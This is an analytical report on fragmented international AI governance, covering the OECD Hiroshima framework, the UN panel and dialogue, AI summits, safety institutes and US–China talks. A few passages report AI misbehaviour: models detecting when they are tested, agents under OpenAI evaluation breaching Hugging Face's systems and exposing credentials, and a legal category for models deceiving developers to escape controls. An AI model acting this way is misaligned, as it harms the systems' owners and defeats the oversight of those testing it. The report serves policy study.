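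More than 50 organizations pledged to use version 2.0, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator. Anthropic and Google were not on the list at the launch, though organizations can report at any time. At most 31 of the organizations that pledged had submitted a report by the end of September. The OECD first asked for reports by 1 September for its next review, but its *Inside AI risk management*, published in November, gives a date of 15 January 2027.

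The new questions produce more comparable results. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* finds that 26 of the 31 organizations build or deploy AI agents, and 20 of these report specific ways to identify the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. No single company's report would reveal such common gaps.

Self-reports to the OECD are weak evidence about safety because developers have the least reason to disclose their most embarrassing facts. The OECD makes each organization responsible for the accuracy of its own report, and being on the public list does not certify that an organization follows the code.

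### Orchestration or delegation?

In the Hiroshima framework, the G7 is the governor, the OECD is the third party and AI developers are the targets. Official descriptions differ on how the work began. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) says the G7 "called on" the OECD to develop monitoring. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* uses "urged" in one version and "tasked" in another. Whether this counts as delegation depends more on the powers involved than on the verb, though "tasked" suggests that it does.

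| Feature | Delegation | Orchestration | Hiroshima framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Principal grants authority | Orchestrator enlists a willing partner | G7 request; the OECD needed no new authority to collect voluntary reports |
| Control | Principal can revoke the authority | Orchestrator can withdraw its support | G7 could withdraw its name, but the OECD could continue |
| Third party's motive | Payment or fear of punishment | Shared goal | The OECD already promoted its own AI principles |
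| Typical failure | Able but unwilling | Willing but unable | The OECD can't compel companies to report |

The arrangement is closer to orchestration on every row. The G7 supplied the code, its name and political backing, while the OECD supplied staff and experience. The G7 as a group can't give the OECD orders. The strongest objection is that all seven G7 countries belong to the OECD and influence its work, but they are only seven of its 38 members. GPAI also supports the framework. Its ministers listed wider participation among their key projects in February 2026.

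The OECD is thus the intermediary in this chain and the G7 is the orchestrator. The OECD coordinates companies' reports, which is different from coordinating the ITU, UNESCO or the UN. It reduces some duplication by aligning its questions with other risk management systems, so companies can reuse what they have prepared elsewhere.

G7 governments also use other intermediaries. Bogen and colleagues count 57 countries and one region in the Hiroshima Friends Group. A separate community of 27 international organizations and companies helps those governments apply the code and encourages developers to report. This is also orchestration, because nobody can order these partners to recruit a developer.

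The whole arrangement depends on continued interest from the G7, whose leaders may be turning their attention elsewhere. Their summit ended without a final communiqué for the second year in a row. According to Xinhua's *No final communique issued at Evian G7 summit* (2026), they published nine separate texts in Évian, partly to avoid drawing attention to differences between the United States and its allies. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to work on frontier AI. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that regulators and cybersecurity experts will help assess the technology's effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs.

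Also, the G7 Research Group notes that founders and chief executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended a working session with the leaders for the first time. Governments that can question developers directly need an intermediary less, but a meeting with a few executives can't replace regular reports from dozens of organizations.

G7 digital ministers returned to frontier AI in October. The chair's statement from their meeting left open the creation of a specialist high-level group (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). Such a group could use the OECD's reports as evidence or ask companies for similar information itself.

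### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN has a broader claim to coordinate because it can invite every government and every other forum. The General Assembly's resolution gave the Global Dialogue a mandate to discuss international cooperation and exchange good practices and lessons, but no authority over other bodies. EJIL: Talk! describes the dialogue as a space that could connect existing processes without replacing them. The Geneva programme on 6 and 7 July 2026 included a segment called "Dialogue of Dialogues".

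More than 4,200 people took part. The main written result was an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, completed on 8 September. NYU CIC's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies child protection as one of the most prominent themes. The next co-chairs will have a harder task, because governments expect them to work towards common understandings on priority subjects at the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

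By the theory's standards, the UN has only some of an orchestrator's tools. It is very good at convening. Its scientific panel can supply information that most governments could not produce themselves. It has little money to offer intermediaries unless governments create the Global Fund for AI that Guterres proposed. Its endorsement would carry weight because every state belongs, but is hard to obtain for the same reason. Many UN members had no part in writing the OECD's AI principles, for example, and would probably resist a UN instruction for everyone to follow them.

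Finding shared goals is the main difficulty, and it is harder on some subjects than others. According to EJIL: Talk!, the discussion of access to AI could produce real commitments. The UN could plausibly orchestrate this work by matching countries that need training with agencies, companies and richer governments willing to provide it. There is much less basis for coordination on frontier risk. EJIL: Talk! found that the statements included very little about which forum should stop AI development from becoming a danger to peace or security.

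The United States allowed the General Assembly to create the dialogue, but it has since warned against anything resembling global governance of AI. At Évian, President Macron said the United States differs from the other six G7 members on subjects including the UN. Orchestration can bypass governments that would block a formal decision, so American opposition does not rule it out. The UN could endorse a common method for testing AI systems and encourage national safety institutes to use it, without asking the United States to join a treaty.

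But the institutes would still need access to American models. The White House briefly tried to review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them, which suggests how hard it would be to get access without American consent. An institute without access would be a typical failed intermediary, willing to help but unable to do the work.

The dialogue's short mandate also makes coordination harder. Unless the General Assembly extends the mandate beyond the New York session, other organizations have little reason to rearrange their programmes around a forum that may not exist in 2028. The UN climate convention was in a far better position when scholars proposed it as a coordinator, because it had a permanent secretariat and regular conferences.

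### Turf competition

A coordinator also needs the other organizations to accept its lead, but each has its own mandate and budget to protect. The best-documented rivalry in AI is between GPAI and the OECD. Brookings reports that Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership and used the OECD mainly for legal and administrative convenience. The OECD's practical projects then attracted experts who wanted their work to have an effect. The two bodies were competing for attention and expertise, even if nobody at the OECD set out to weaken GPAI. The Brookings commentary strongly favours the OECD, but GPAI's own concept note confirms that the hosting talks failed and that the two secretariats overlapped.

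Money mattered in that case, though the membership fees were small. Six non-OECD countries paying €20,000 each would contribute €120,000 a year. Brookings estimates that a new international AI body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. It argues that this money would have to come from existing programmes or from rich donors who would expect influence in return. Established organizations therefore have a financial reason to argue that no new body is necessary, and founders of a new body have a reason to exaggerate the gaps in existing ones. This inference from incentives doesn't prove that any particular organization has acted this way.

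Mandates overlap inside the UN system. UNESCO has a recommendation on AI ethics, the ITU writes technical standards, and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies works on digital policy for the Secretary-General. These tasks could be separate, but the ITU has moved well beyond standards. It held its own AI Governance Dialogue a year before the General Assembly's. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) includes the event's ten "pillars" for AI governance, the first of which is to move from principles to practice. Much of the content of these pillars could equally have come from UNESCO, the OECD or the UN itself.

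Organizations describe themselves in ways that suggest they are competing for attention. On its website for the Global Dialogue, the United Nations announced that for the first time "every country has a seat at the table of AI". Yet UNESCO's 193 member states had already adopted a text on AI in 2021, and the ITU's membership is just as broad. The OECD (2026) calls the Hiroshima framework the only global one through which companies report on safe and trustworthy AI, though companies in most countries are not eligible. Organizations that depend on governments for money have to explain why they are needed, so they make such claims more to stand out than out of hostility to others.

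There are also signs of cooperation. The ITU and UNESCO jointly lead the UN's inter-agency working group on AI, in which agencies exchange information and plan joint work. The terms of GPAI's merger let UNESCO remain an observer. Neither arrangement gives anyone the power to stop agencies from duplicating each other's work. An agency can attend every coordination meeting and still publish its own principles, and the ITU and UNESCO may share leadership only because neither would accept the other in charge.

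The ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission could add to the overlap. It will duplicate little if it concentrates on the ITU's standards and annual summit, but if it recommends general AI policy, it will address many of the same issues as the Global Dialogue and the OECD and give governments another set of recommendations to compare.

Overlap of this kind does not prove rivalry among the UN agencies. Better evidence would be an agency lobbying against another's mandate, refusing to share data, or asking governments for money to repeat work it knew another was doing. The dispute over GPAI's secretariat comes close to this. The evidence of rivalry among the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office is mostly that their mandates and documents are similar, which could also result from governments asking several organizations for the same thing.

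## Do overlapping AI bodies complement or obstruct each other?

Two organizations with similar mandates may divide one task sensibly and duplicate each other's work on another. AI bodies have now produced enough work in scientific assessment, incident reporting and technical standards to allow a comparison.

### Two scientific assessments

Governments now receive two international reports on the science of AI. Leaders at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for the first, the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February. The UN's scientific panel on AI produces the other. In its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the UN General Assembly asks the panel for one report a year and allows shorter thematic briefs.

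| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Authors | Over 30 writers, with reviewers nominated by over 30 countries and organizations | 40 members with three-year terms, at most two of any nationality |
| Scope | Risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
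| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec | UN digital office, with members from the ITU and UNESCO |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Yoshua Bengio's role | Chair, with ultimate responsibility for the text | One of two co-chairs |

The division of labour was deliberate. The first edition of the Safety Report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio's team dropped these subjects from the second edition, partly to complement the UN panel's work. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 covers much of what the Safety Report leaves out, such as child safety, human rights and the poor performance of AI in most of the world's languages (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). For example, machine translation into Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous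 antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

The two reports mostly agree where they overlap. Both describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that wait for firm evidence about a risk may act too late, but those that act early may choose the wrong measures. Both warn that AI systems are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in their July discussion thought views of AI risk were converging across forums, partly because of these reports.

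This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the two teams did not work independently. The UN panel cites the Safety Report for the evidence dilemma and several other findings. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, helps lead both teams. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. Because they share experts, the teams are less likely to contradict each other, but also less likely to catch each other's mistakes.

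Bengio has more influence over the Safety Report than over the UN panel's text. He oversaw the Safety Report from beginning to end, whereas on the panel he shares the chair with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, and the text represents a broad consensus of 40 members. The panel elected him only in March 2026, after the Safety Report had narrowed its scope, so his double role can't explain the narrower scope.

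The division of labour became less clear in September. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had planned briefs on subjects such as the environment and child safety, but its first concerned loss of control, which also has its own chapter in the Safety Report. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced an assessment of how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people can reliably control today's AI agents.

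The overlap in subject was probably useful, because the Safety Report came out in February, before the breach, and annual reports on AI go out of date quickly. The Safety Report stated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of between 2^(12/7) = 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8 in a year, so half an hour would become between about 1.6 and 4 hours before the next edition appears.

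Critics object more to the content of the brief than to the overlap. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model, and so drew attention away from the company's liability. This is a little unfair, since the panel also said that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and called that the immediate lesson. But the diagnosis matters, because a government that blames the company will probably look to liability law, while one that blames the training method will look for technical safeguards.

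AI bodies come closest to contradicting each other over the definition of AI. The UN's scientific panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) acknowledges that the full definition borrows from the OECD and the EU's AI Act, but argues that the changes obscure the role of the people who design AI. The panel's wording has no legal force, so the practical damage is small for now. It would grow if governments copied the wording into law, because the OECD's definition is one of the few things that most AI bodies share.

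The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doesn't acknowledge much overlap. Its *FAQ* calls the panel's position "distinct and complementary" and contrasts its regular assessments with one-off reports, but doesn't mention the Safety Report, which is also a series. Still, the panel and the Safety Report are a fairly good example of complementary fragmentation. The Safety Report covers frontier risk in more depth, while the panel has a direct route to governments because it must present its findings at every UN Global Dialogue.

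### Incident reports

Aviation became safer partly because airlines and regulators learned from each other's accidents. AI bodies would like to do the same, but they can't compare or count incidents until they agree on what an incident is.

In 2024, the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It defined an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Two laws use narrower categories.

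| Scheme | What counts | Who must report |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | Harm that happened (incident) or plausibly could (hazard) | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents", such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident, including a loss of control that kills or injures someone | Developers of frontier models |

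These schemes could classify the Hugging Face breach differently. It exposed internal datasets and credentials, according to Tanner and colleagues, so it would probably count as an incident under the OECD's definition. The EU's duty for high-risk systems probably would not cover it, because OpenAI was still testing the agents and had not sold them as a high-risk product. California's category for loss of control requires a death or an injury, but another category covers models that deceive their developers to escape controls. Whether the breach would be covered in California might therefore depend on how the agents had behaved.

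Some of this difference is a reasonable division of labour. The OECD offers a common vocabulary, and legislators decide which events are serious enough to justify a legal duty to report. A law that made companies report every hazard would overwhelm regulators with reports. The schemes also share some foundations, since California's categories draw on the International AI Safety Report.

The databases duplicate each other more directly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) each maintain an incident database. If one listed 100 incidents in a year and the other listed 80, the combined number of distinct incidents could be anywhere from 100, if the larger list contained the smaller, to 180, if they shared none. Without a common way to identify each incident, a government couldn't tell whether incidents were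 rising or the two teams had started to collect different ones.

Participants in the July discussion warned that diverging methods could make AI incidents hard to assess across jurisdictions. California and New York have coordinated their definitions, and the OECD has encouraged companies that report under the Hiroshima framework to use its categories. The EU has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, which will probably delay incident reports too. For now, the main problem in Europe is a shortage of reports, more than conflicts between them.

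So the schemes divide the work in principle but don't yet fit together. They could fit together without identical laws if every scheme recorded the same basic facts, such as the system involved, the type of harm and whether the harm occurred. Each legislature could then keep its own threshold, and researchers could still combine the data.

### Technical standards

A joint committee of ISO and the IEC does the main international work on AI standards. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have their own joint committee, which writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants counted the approval of that committee's first standard among the summer's successes.

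Having both an international and a European committee makes sense. ISO and IEC standards are voluntary and have to suit organizations worldwide. Once the European Commission formally accepts a European standard under the AI Act, regulators presume that a company following it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European committee therefore has to follow the Act closely. Long-standing agreements let the European and international organizations adopt each other's work, so the European committee can use an international standard where it fits and write a new one where it doesn't.

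ISO standards don't always fit the AI Act, because the two can define "risk" differently. ISO's general guidance defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and an organization can start from its own objectives. The AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm, and is mainly concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects a small number of disabled applicants, an employer might record this as a minor risk to its recruitment goals, while under the Act it could be serious.

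A company can satisfy both definitions by assessing both kinds of risk, but this creates extra work. A certificate for an international standard doesn't show that a company complies with European law. Some duplication results from the law requiring more than the standard does.

AI model testing is more crowded. At the ITU's summit in July, one workshop continued the ITU's work on benchmarks, and a Chinese government research institute launched its own initiative to pool evaluation methods from around the world. The network of AI safety institutes also compares methods. The UN panel lists ISO, the IEC, the engineers' association IEEE, the safety institutes and an industry forum among the venues for such discussions, and calls each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

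This could become chaotic fragmentation if the groups produce rival tests. Participants in the July discussion thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. Agents from different countries will have to deal with one another, for instance when one buys from another. Incompatible rules for identifying an agent or limiting its powers would therefore cause more trouble than two similar guides to good management.

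### Can different rules do the same job?

*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026), from the University of Cambridge, offers a more optimistic view of overlap. It describes an analysis of 1,041 AI policy documents issued over a decade by international bodies including the UN, the OECD, the World Trade Organization, NATO, the African Union, the G20, ASEAN and APEC. The researchers found similar priorities across these bodies, although they had expected a split along geopolitical lines. The shared priorities included accountability for algorithms, data protection, help for workers, and uses of AI in health and climate policy.

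The bodies disagreed more about methods. Turobov compares four approaches to transparency:

- APEC relies on officials who review an AI system before it goes into use and keep the final say.
- ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them.
- The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local cultures.
- The G20 asks its members to follow shared principles in their own ways.

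Turobov argues that all four let people examine, contest and correct decisions made with AI, and calls this shared outcome functional equivalence. If it holds, governments could cooperate by recognizing each other's rules as good enough, without first agreeing on a single set.

The idea is useful, but the transparency example doesn't establish it. If a bank's AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan under the first approach, an official may have approved the system beforehand, but the applicant might never learn that it was involved. Under the second, the applicant knows but may have no way to appeal. Either rule might be sensible, but they protect the applicant at different points. Two rules are equivalent only for a particular purpose, so someone has to check whether they are equivalent for the purpose in question.

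The bodies did not converge very independently. Indonesia belongs to ASEAN, APEC and the G20, the African Union is also a member of the G20, and the G20 drew its AI principles from the OECD's. Some of the similarity probably comes from the same governments bringing the same language to several meetings. Turobov also thinks the convergence will last because the bodies reached it independently, in response to shared problems, but these connections weaken that argument.

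A smaller study from the same project found a disagreement over data. According to the Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025), researchers read 327 documents from APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20, published between 2015 and 2024. APEC and the G20 promote cross-border data flows, while ASEAN and the African Union put more weight on keeping control of data at home. The researchers think both positions are rational and can coexist. Both can appear in a declaration, but a company that wants to move medical records out of a country needs to know which one applies.

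Nine organizations that all prioritize accountability and data protection may be reinforcing one another, but they may also be duplicating one another's work. The Cambridge finding is therefore compatible with the earlier finding by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg that AI institutions divide tasks only weakly.

The most important limit of Turobov's article is that it relies on policy documents, which record what organizations want others to think they will do. They don't show whether a government reviewed an AI system, told anyone about it or corrected a mistake. The article also doesn't explain how the team coded the documents, so it is hard to judge how similar two priorities had to be to count as convergent. A stronger test would follow the same complaint through several countries and compare what happened to the person who made it.

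### When overlap becomes open conflict

Many overlaps never cause a dispute. In *The complex effects of regime complexity* (European Journal of International Relations, 2025), Kreuder-Sonnen, Schmotz and Zürn argue that the effect of an overlap depends on why somebody turns it into a dispute. They study interface conflicts, in which actors take opposite sides over which institution's norms or rules should prevail. They focus on these because, as Kreuder-Sonnen and Zürn explain in *After fragmentation* (2020), two rules may look incompatible to an outside observer, but a conflict exists only when the governments or organizations involved treat it as one.

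The model distinguishes two kinds of conflict by their origin:

- A non-instrumental conflict is a side effect of specialization. Something new happens, and two institutions respond in incompatible ways because they have different jobs. Neither side necessarily wants to weaken the other, so they are likely to cooperate, and the institutions may end up better connected than before.
- An instrumental conflict is deliberate. An actor sets one rule against another to gain a political advantage. The parties are then less likely to cooperate, and the institutions are more likely to drift apart.

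Kreuder-Sonnen and colleagues applied cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar cases, to 77 interface conflicts and found benign, malign and hybrid groups. They then followed the sequence of events in cases from each group. The hybrid group suggests that motive and outcome don't always fully match.

The 77 cases can't show how often overlap leads to conflict, because they include only overlaps that became conflicts. Motives are also hard to observe. Researchers who infer a hostile motive from a refusal to cooperate make the theory's prediction true by definition, so they need separate evidence of why a conflict began.

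The UN's scientific panel is a good case for the model because its creation produced two very different reactions. In one, the International AI Safety Report's team adjusted the scope of the report, which overlapped with the panel. The model doesn't strictly cover this reaction because there was no open conflict, though it was cooperative, as non-instrumental reactions are.

The US government objected to the panel. The Inquirer quotes an American representative saying that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to influence from authoritarian governments. The official also complained that the selection of members was not transparent. The UN replied that the 40 members were selected from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office.

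This was certainly a dispute, and the argument about authority suggests a political motive. A complaint about procedure alone would have suggested the non-instrumental kind, since the UN could have answered it by publishing more about the selection. But the United States did not clearly set another institution's rules against the panel's. It could have promoted the Safety Report as the better assessment, yet Bengio and colleagues don't list it among the countries that nominated advisers to that report. The American position seems closer to rejecting international authority in general than to a conflict between two institutions.

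The dispute therefore fits the instrumental type only partly, and its effects so far are mixed. The panel went ahead with two American scientists among its members, and an American official spoke at the Global Dialogue where the panel presented its report. The dispute would fit much better if the United States backed a rival assessment, for example through the AI partnership it formed with 34 other countries in June 2026. Under the model, the expected result would then be two competing accounts of the science, each with its own group of governments.

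### The six criteria applied to AI

Keohane and Victor proposed six criteria for judging whether a regime complex works well. The judgements below apply them to the AI bodies as a group and are rough, since a standard for company management and a scientific report do different jobs. The group does best on knowledge and worst on accountability. Better coordination would help most with coherence and determinacy, while accountability depends more on whether governments are willing to impose duties on AI developers.

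| Criterion | Judgement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Mixed | The Safety Report narrowed its scope to complement the UN panel, but incident schemes use different thresholds and regional bodies disagree about data flows |
| Accountability | Low | The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that developers largely design their own safety evaluations and choose most of the test data that government experts see |
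| Effectiveness | Mostly unknown, probably low | The panel found over 40 types of governance instrument, which rarely measure their real-world effects |
| Determinacy | Low | The same event can be an incident under one scheme and not another, and no body can settle which definition applies |
| Sustainability | Mixed | Many bodies could survive the loss of one, but the UN General Assembly may reconsider the panel and the Global Dialogue at a review that the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates to September 2027 |
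| Epistemic quality | Fairly good on science, weak on rules | Two regular assessments and a brief within months of a major incident, but no body has to change its rules in response |

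## Has fragmentation helped or hindered the governance of frontier risk?

A group of institutions can coordinate poorly and still reduce a particular danger. The table lists the five outcomes that matter most for frontier risk, where each stood in October 2023, just before the first AI summit, and what would count as progress since then.

| Outcome | October 2023 | What would count as progress |
|---|---|---|
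| Shared understanding of risk | No international scientific assessment of frontier AI | The United States, China and others accept a common account of the dangers |
| Testing | A small British taskforce; developers mostly tested their own systems | Government experts test systems before release and can compare results |
| Company commitments | General voluntary pledges to the White House | Specific promises that outsiders can check |
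| Binding limits | No international ones | Legal duties that a developer can't drop at will |
| US–China crisis contact | No channel for AI | A staffed channel with agreed reasons for using it |

### Four summits

Each AI summit had a different host, and each host chose its own emphasis.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main texts | Promises on frontier risk | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Identify shared risks; a smaller group backed government testing | British and American safety institutes; the International AI Safety Report |
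| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; China signed neither text | Governments to work on thresholds for severe risk; companies to publish safety frameworks | 12 of 20 companies had published by March 2025; governments agreed no thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | Over 60 countries, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom | Nothing new | Governments began dropping "safety" from the names of their institutes |
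| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No new limits; companies promised usage data and tests in more languages | Future hosts named up to 2028 |

The Bletchley summit contributed most to shared understanding. The United States and China both signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. China was not in that group, so it was left out of the practical work even at the summit best known for including it.

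The most specific promises came from the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies, and later 20, agreed to publish frameworks setting thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. However, each company set its own thresholds, and nobody could penalize a company that ignored them. Governments also agreed at Seoul to work on common thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, but they did not complete that work.

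France renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit. Chesterman reports that many attendees thought it was more of a trade show for AI than a forum for managing it. The Paris statement praised the earlier summits and noted the companies' commitments but added none on frontier risk. The United States and Britain refused to sign it for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, while the British government complained that the text did too little on national security.

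India emphasized AI's impact and the distribution of its benefits. In New Delhi, companies promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test it in more languages. These promises are useful but mostly concern everyday use. The declarations attracted more signatures as they demanded less on frontier risk. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that wider participation could displace sustained work on frontier AI. They also note that the summits still depend on their hosts' agendas and an improvised secretariat.

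### The network of safety institutes

Britain turned its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its nine founding states were Kenya and all the countries in the Seoul agreement except Germany and Italy. China did not join, and in February 2025 it presented its own counterpart, an association of Chinese research bodies.

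The network had run three joint testing exercises by mid-2025. In the first, on Meta's Llama 3.1 model, small differences in how the institutes ran a test affected the results. The second compared two models in ten languages and found somewhat weaker safeguards outside English. The third tested AI agents for problems such as leaking sensitive information and helping with fraud.

These exercises helped the institutes make their results comparable, but they could not have prevented a dangerous release because the models tested were already public. Two members, the British and American institutes, came closer in late 2024 when they worked without the others to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before their release.

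Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. In December 2025, the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Although the administration disliked the word "safety", it increased the number of developers with testing agreements from two to five. Tanner and colleagues report that CAISI, which already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, announced further ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

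An executive order in June then created a separate arrangement, under which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing, puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether this access will feed into CAISI's tests or run alongside them. Poorly coordinated overlap can evidently develop inside one government as well as between international bodies.

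### The United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have mostly discussed their most sensitive AI concerns with each other. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the former US official Ryan Hass calls the talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they could achieve. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi still agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

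President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesman as saying that the two leaders had agreed to start official talks on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covered Boeing aircraft, beef and soybeans but did not mention AI. In June, The Next Web described an understanding to work on AI guardrails, with few details. According to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), nothing had been signed by mid-September.

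The first AI talks under the Trump administration took place later that month, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Trump, however, posted publicly that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the US Department of Justice was guardrail enough.

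After Xi's visit to Washington, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one says "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, though the summit produced no major breakthrough.

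In November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be the first real link between China and the kind of work the safety institutes do. The incident channel is still mostly an intention. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

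Bessent wants the United States and China to warn each other about serious incidents involving their own models, but they have no agreed threshold for what to report. After agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, Washington could have reported the breach as a sign of what such agents can do, or kept quiet because no Chinese system was affected. Until the two governments agree on a threshold, each will decide for itself, and will be least willing to report the most embarrassing incidents.

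Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control. Bessent nevertheless announced an agreement on military AI the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. One requires human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other bars AI from acting autonomously in "major military actions". A drone strike on a single vehicle would need human involvement under the first version but perhaps not under the second. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

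Trade negotiators now coordinate much of this contact, whereas diplomats and science officials led the 2024 talks. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this is because the negotiators already meet often and have a stable channel. The disadvantage is that safety may be traded for concessions on chips or tariffs. That had not happened by November, when the leaders reached their understanding at the Shenzhen meeting even though Washington had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days earlier.

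### The case that fragmentation helped

Britain could hold a summit on frontier risk within months because it did not need the approval of 193 governments. Scientists commissioned by the summit published an interim report six months later. UN members agreed in September 2024 to create their own scientific panel, which published its preliminary report 22 months later. The comparison is a little unfair to the UN, because its panel has a broader subject and had to satisfy every region. Even so, waiting for the UN would probably have delayed a first report by about two years.

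The summits also secured stronger commitments from companies than the UN did. In Seoul, companies made a specific promise with a deadline. Chesterman points out that in the UN's Global Digital Compact, governments committed themselves to making their digital laws comply with human rights law but merely "call[ed] on" companies to respect human rights.

The Paris summit deadline seems to have led companies to publish safety policies. About half of the 12 policies in place by March 2025 appeared in February, the month of the summit. Commercial pressure or public concern would not explain why several companies finished in the same few days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published policies before the Seoul summit set the deadline, so it can't explain those.

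Separate institutions also gave work on frontier risk some protection. When France and India turned the summits towards other subjects, the British institute kept testing models and the Safety Report's team produced a second edition. If one organization had run the summits, the testing and the science, a change in its priorities could have affected all three.

China's inclusion is a weaker argument. China signed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul texts, and it has no part in the network. Its useful contact with the United States on incidents and testing came through bilateral talks, which didn't depend on the summits.

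### The case that it hindered

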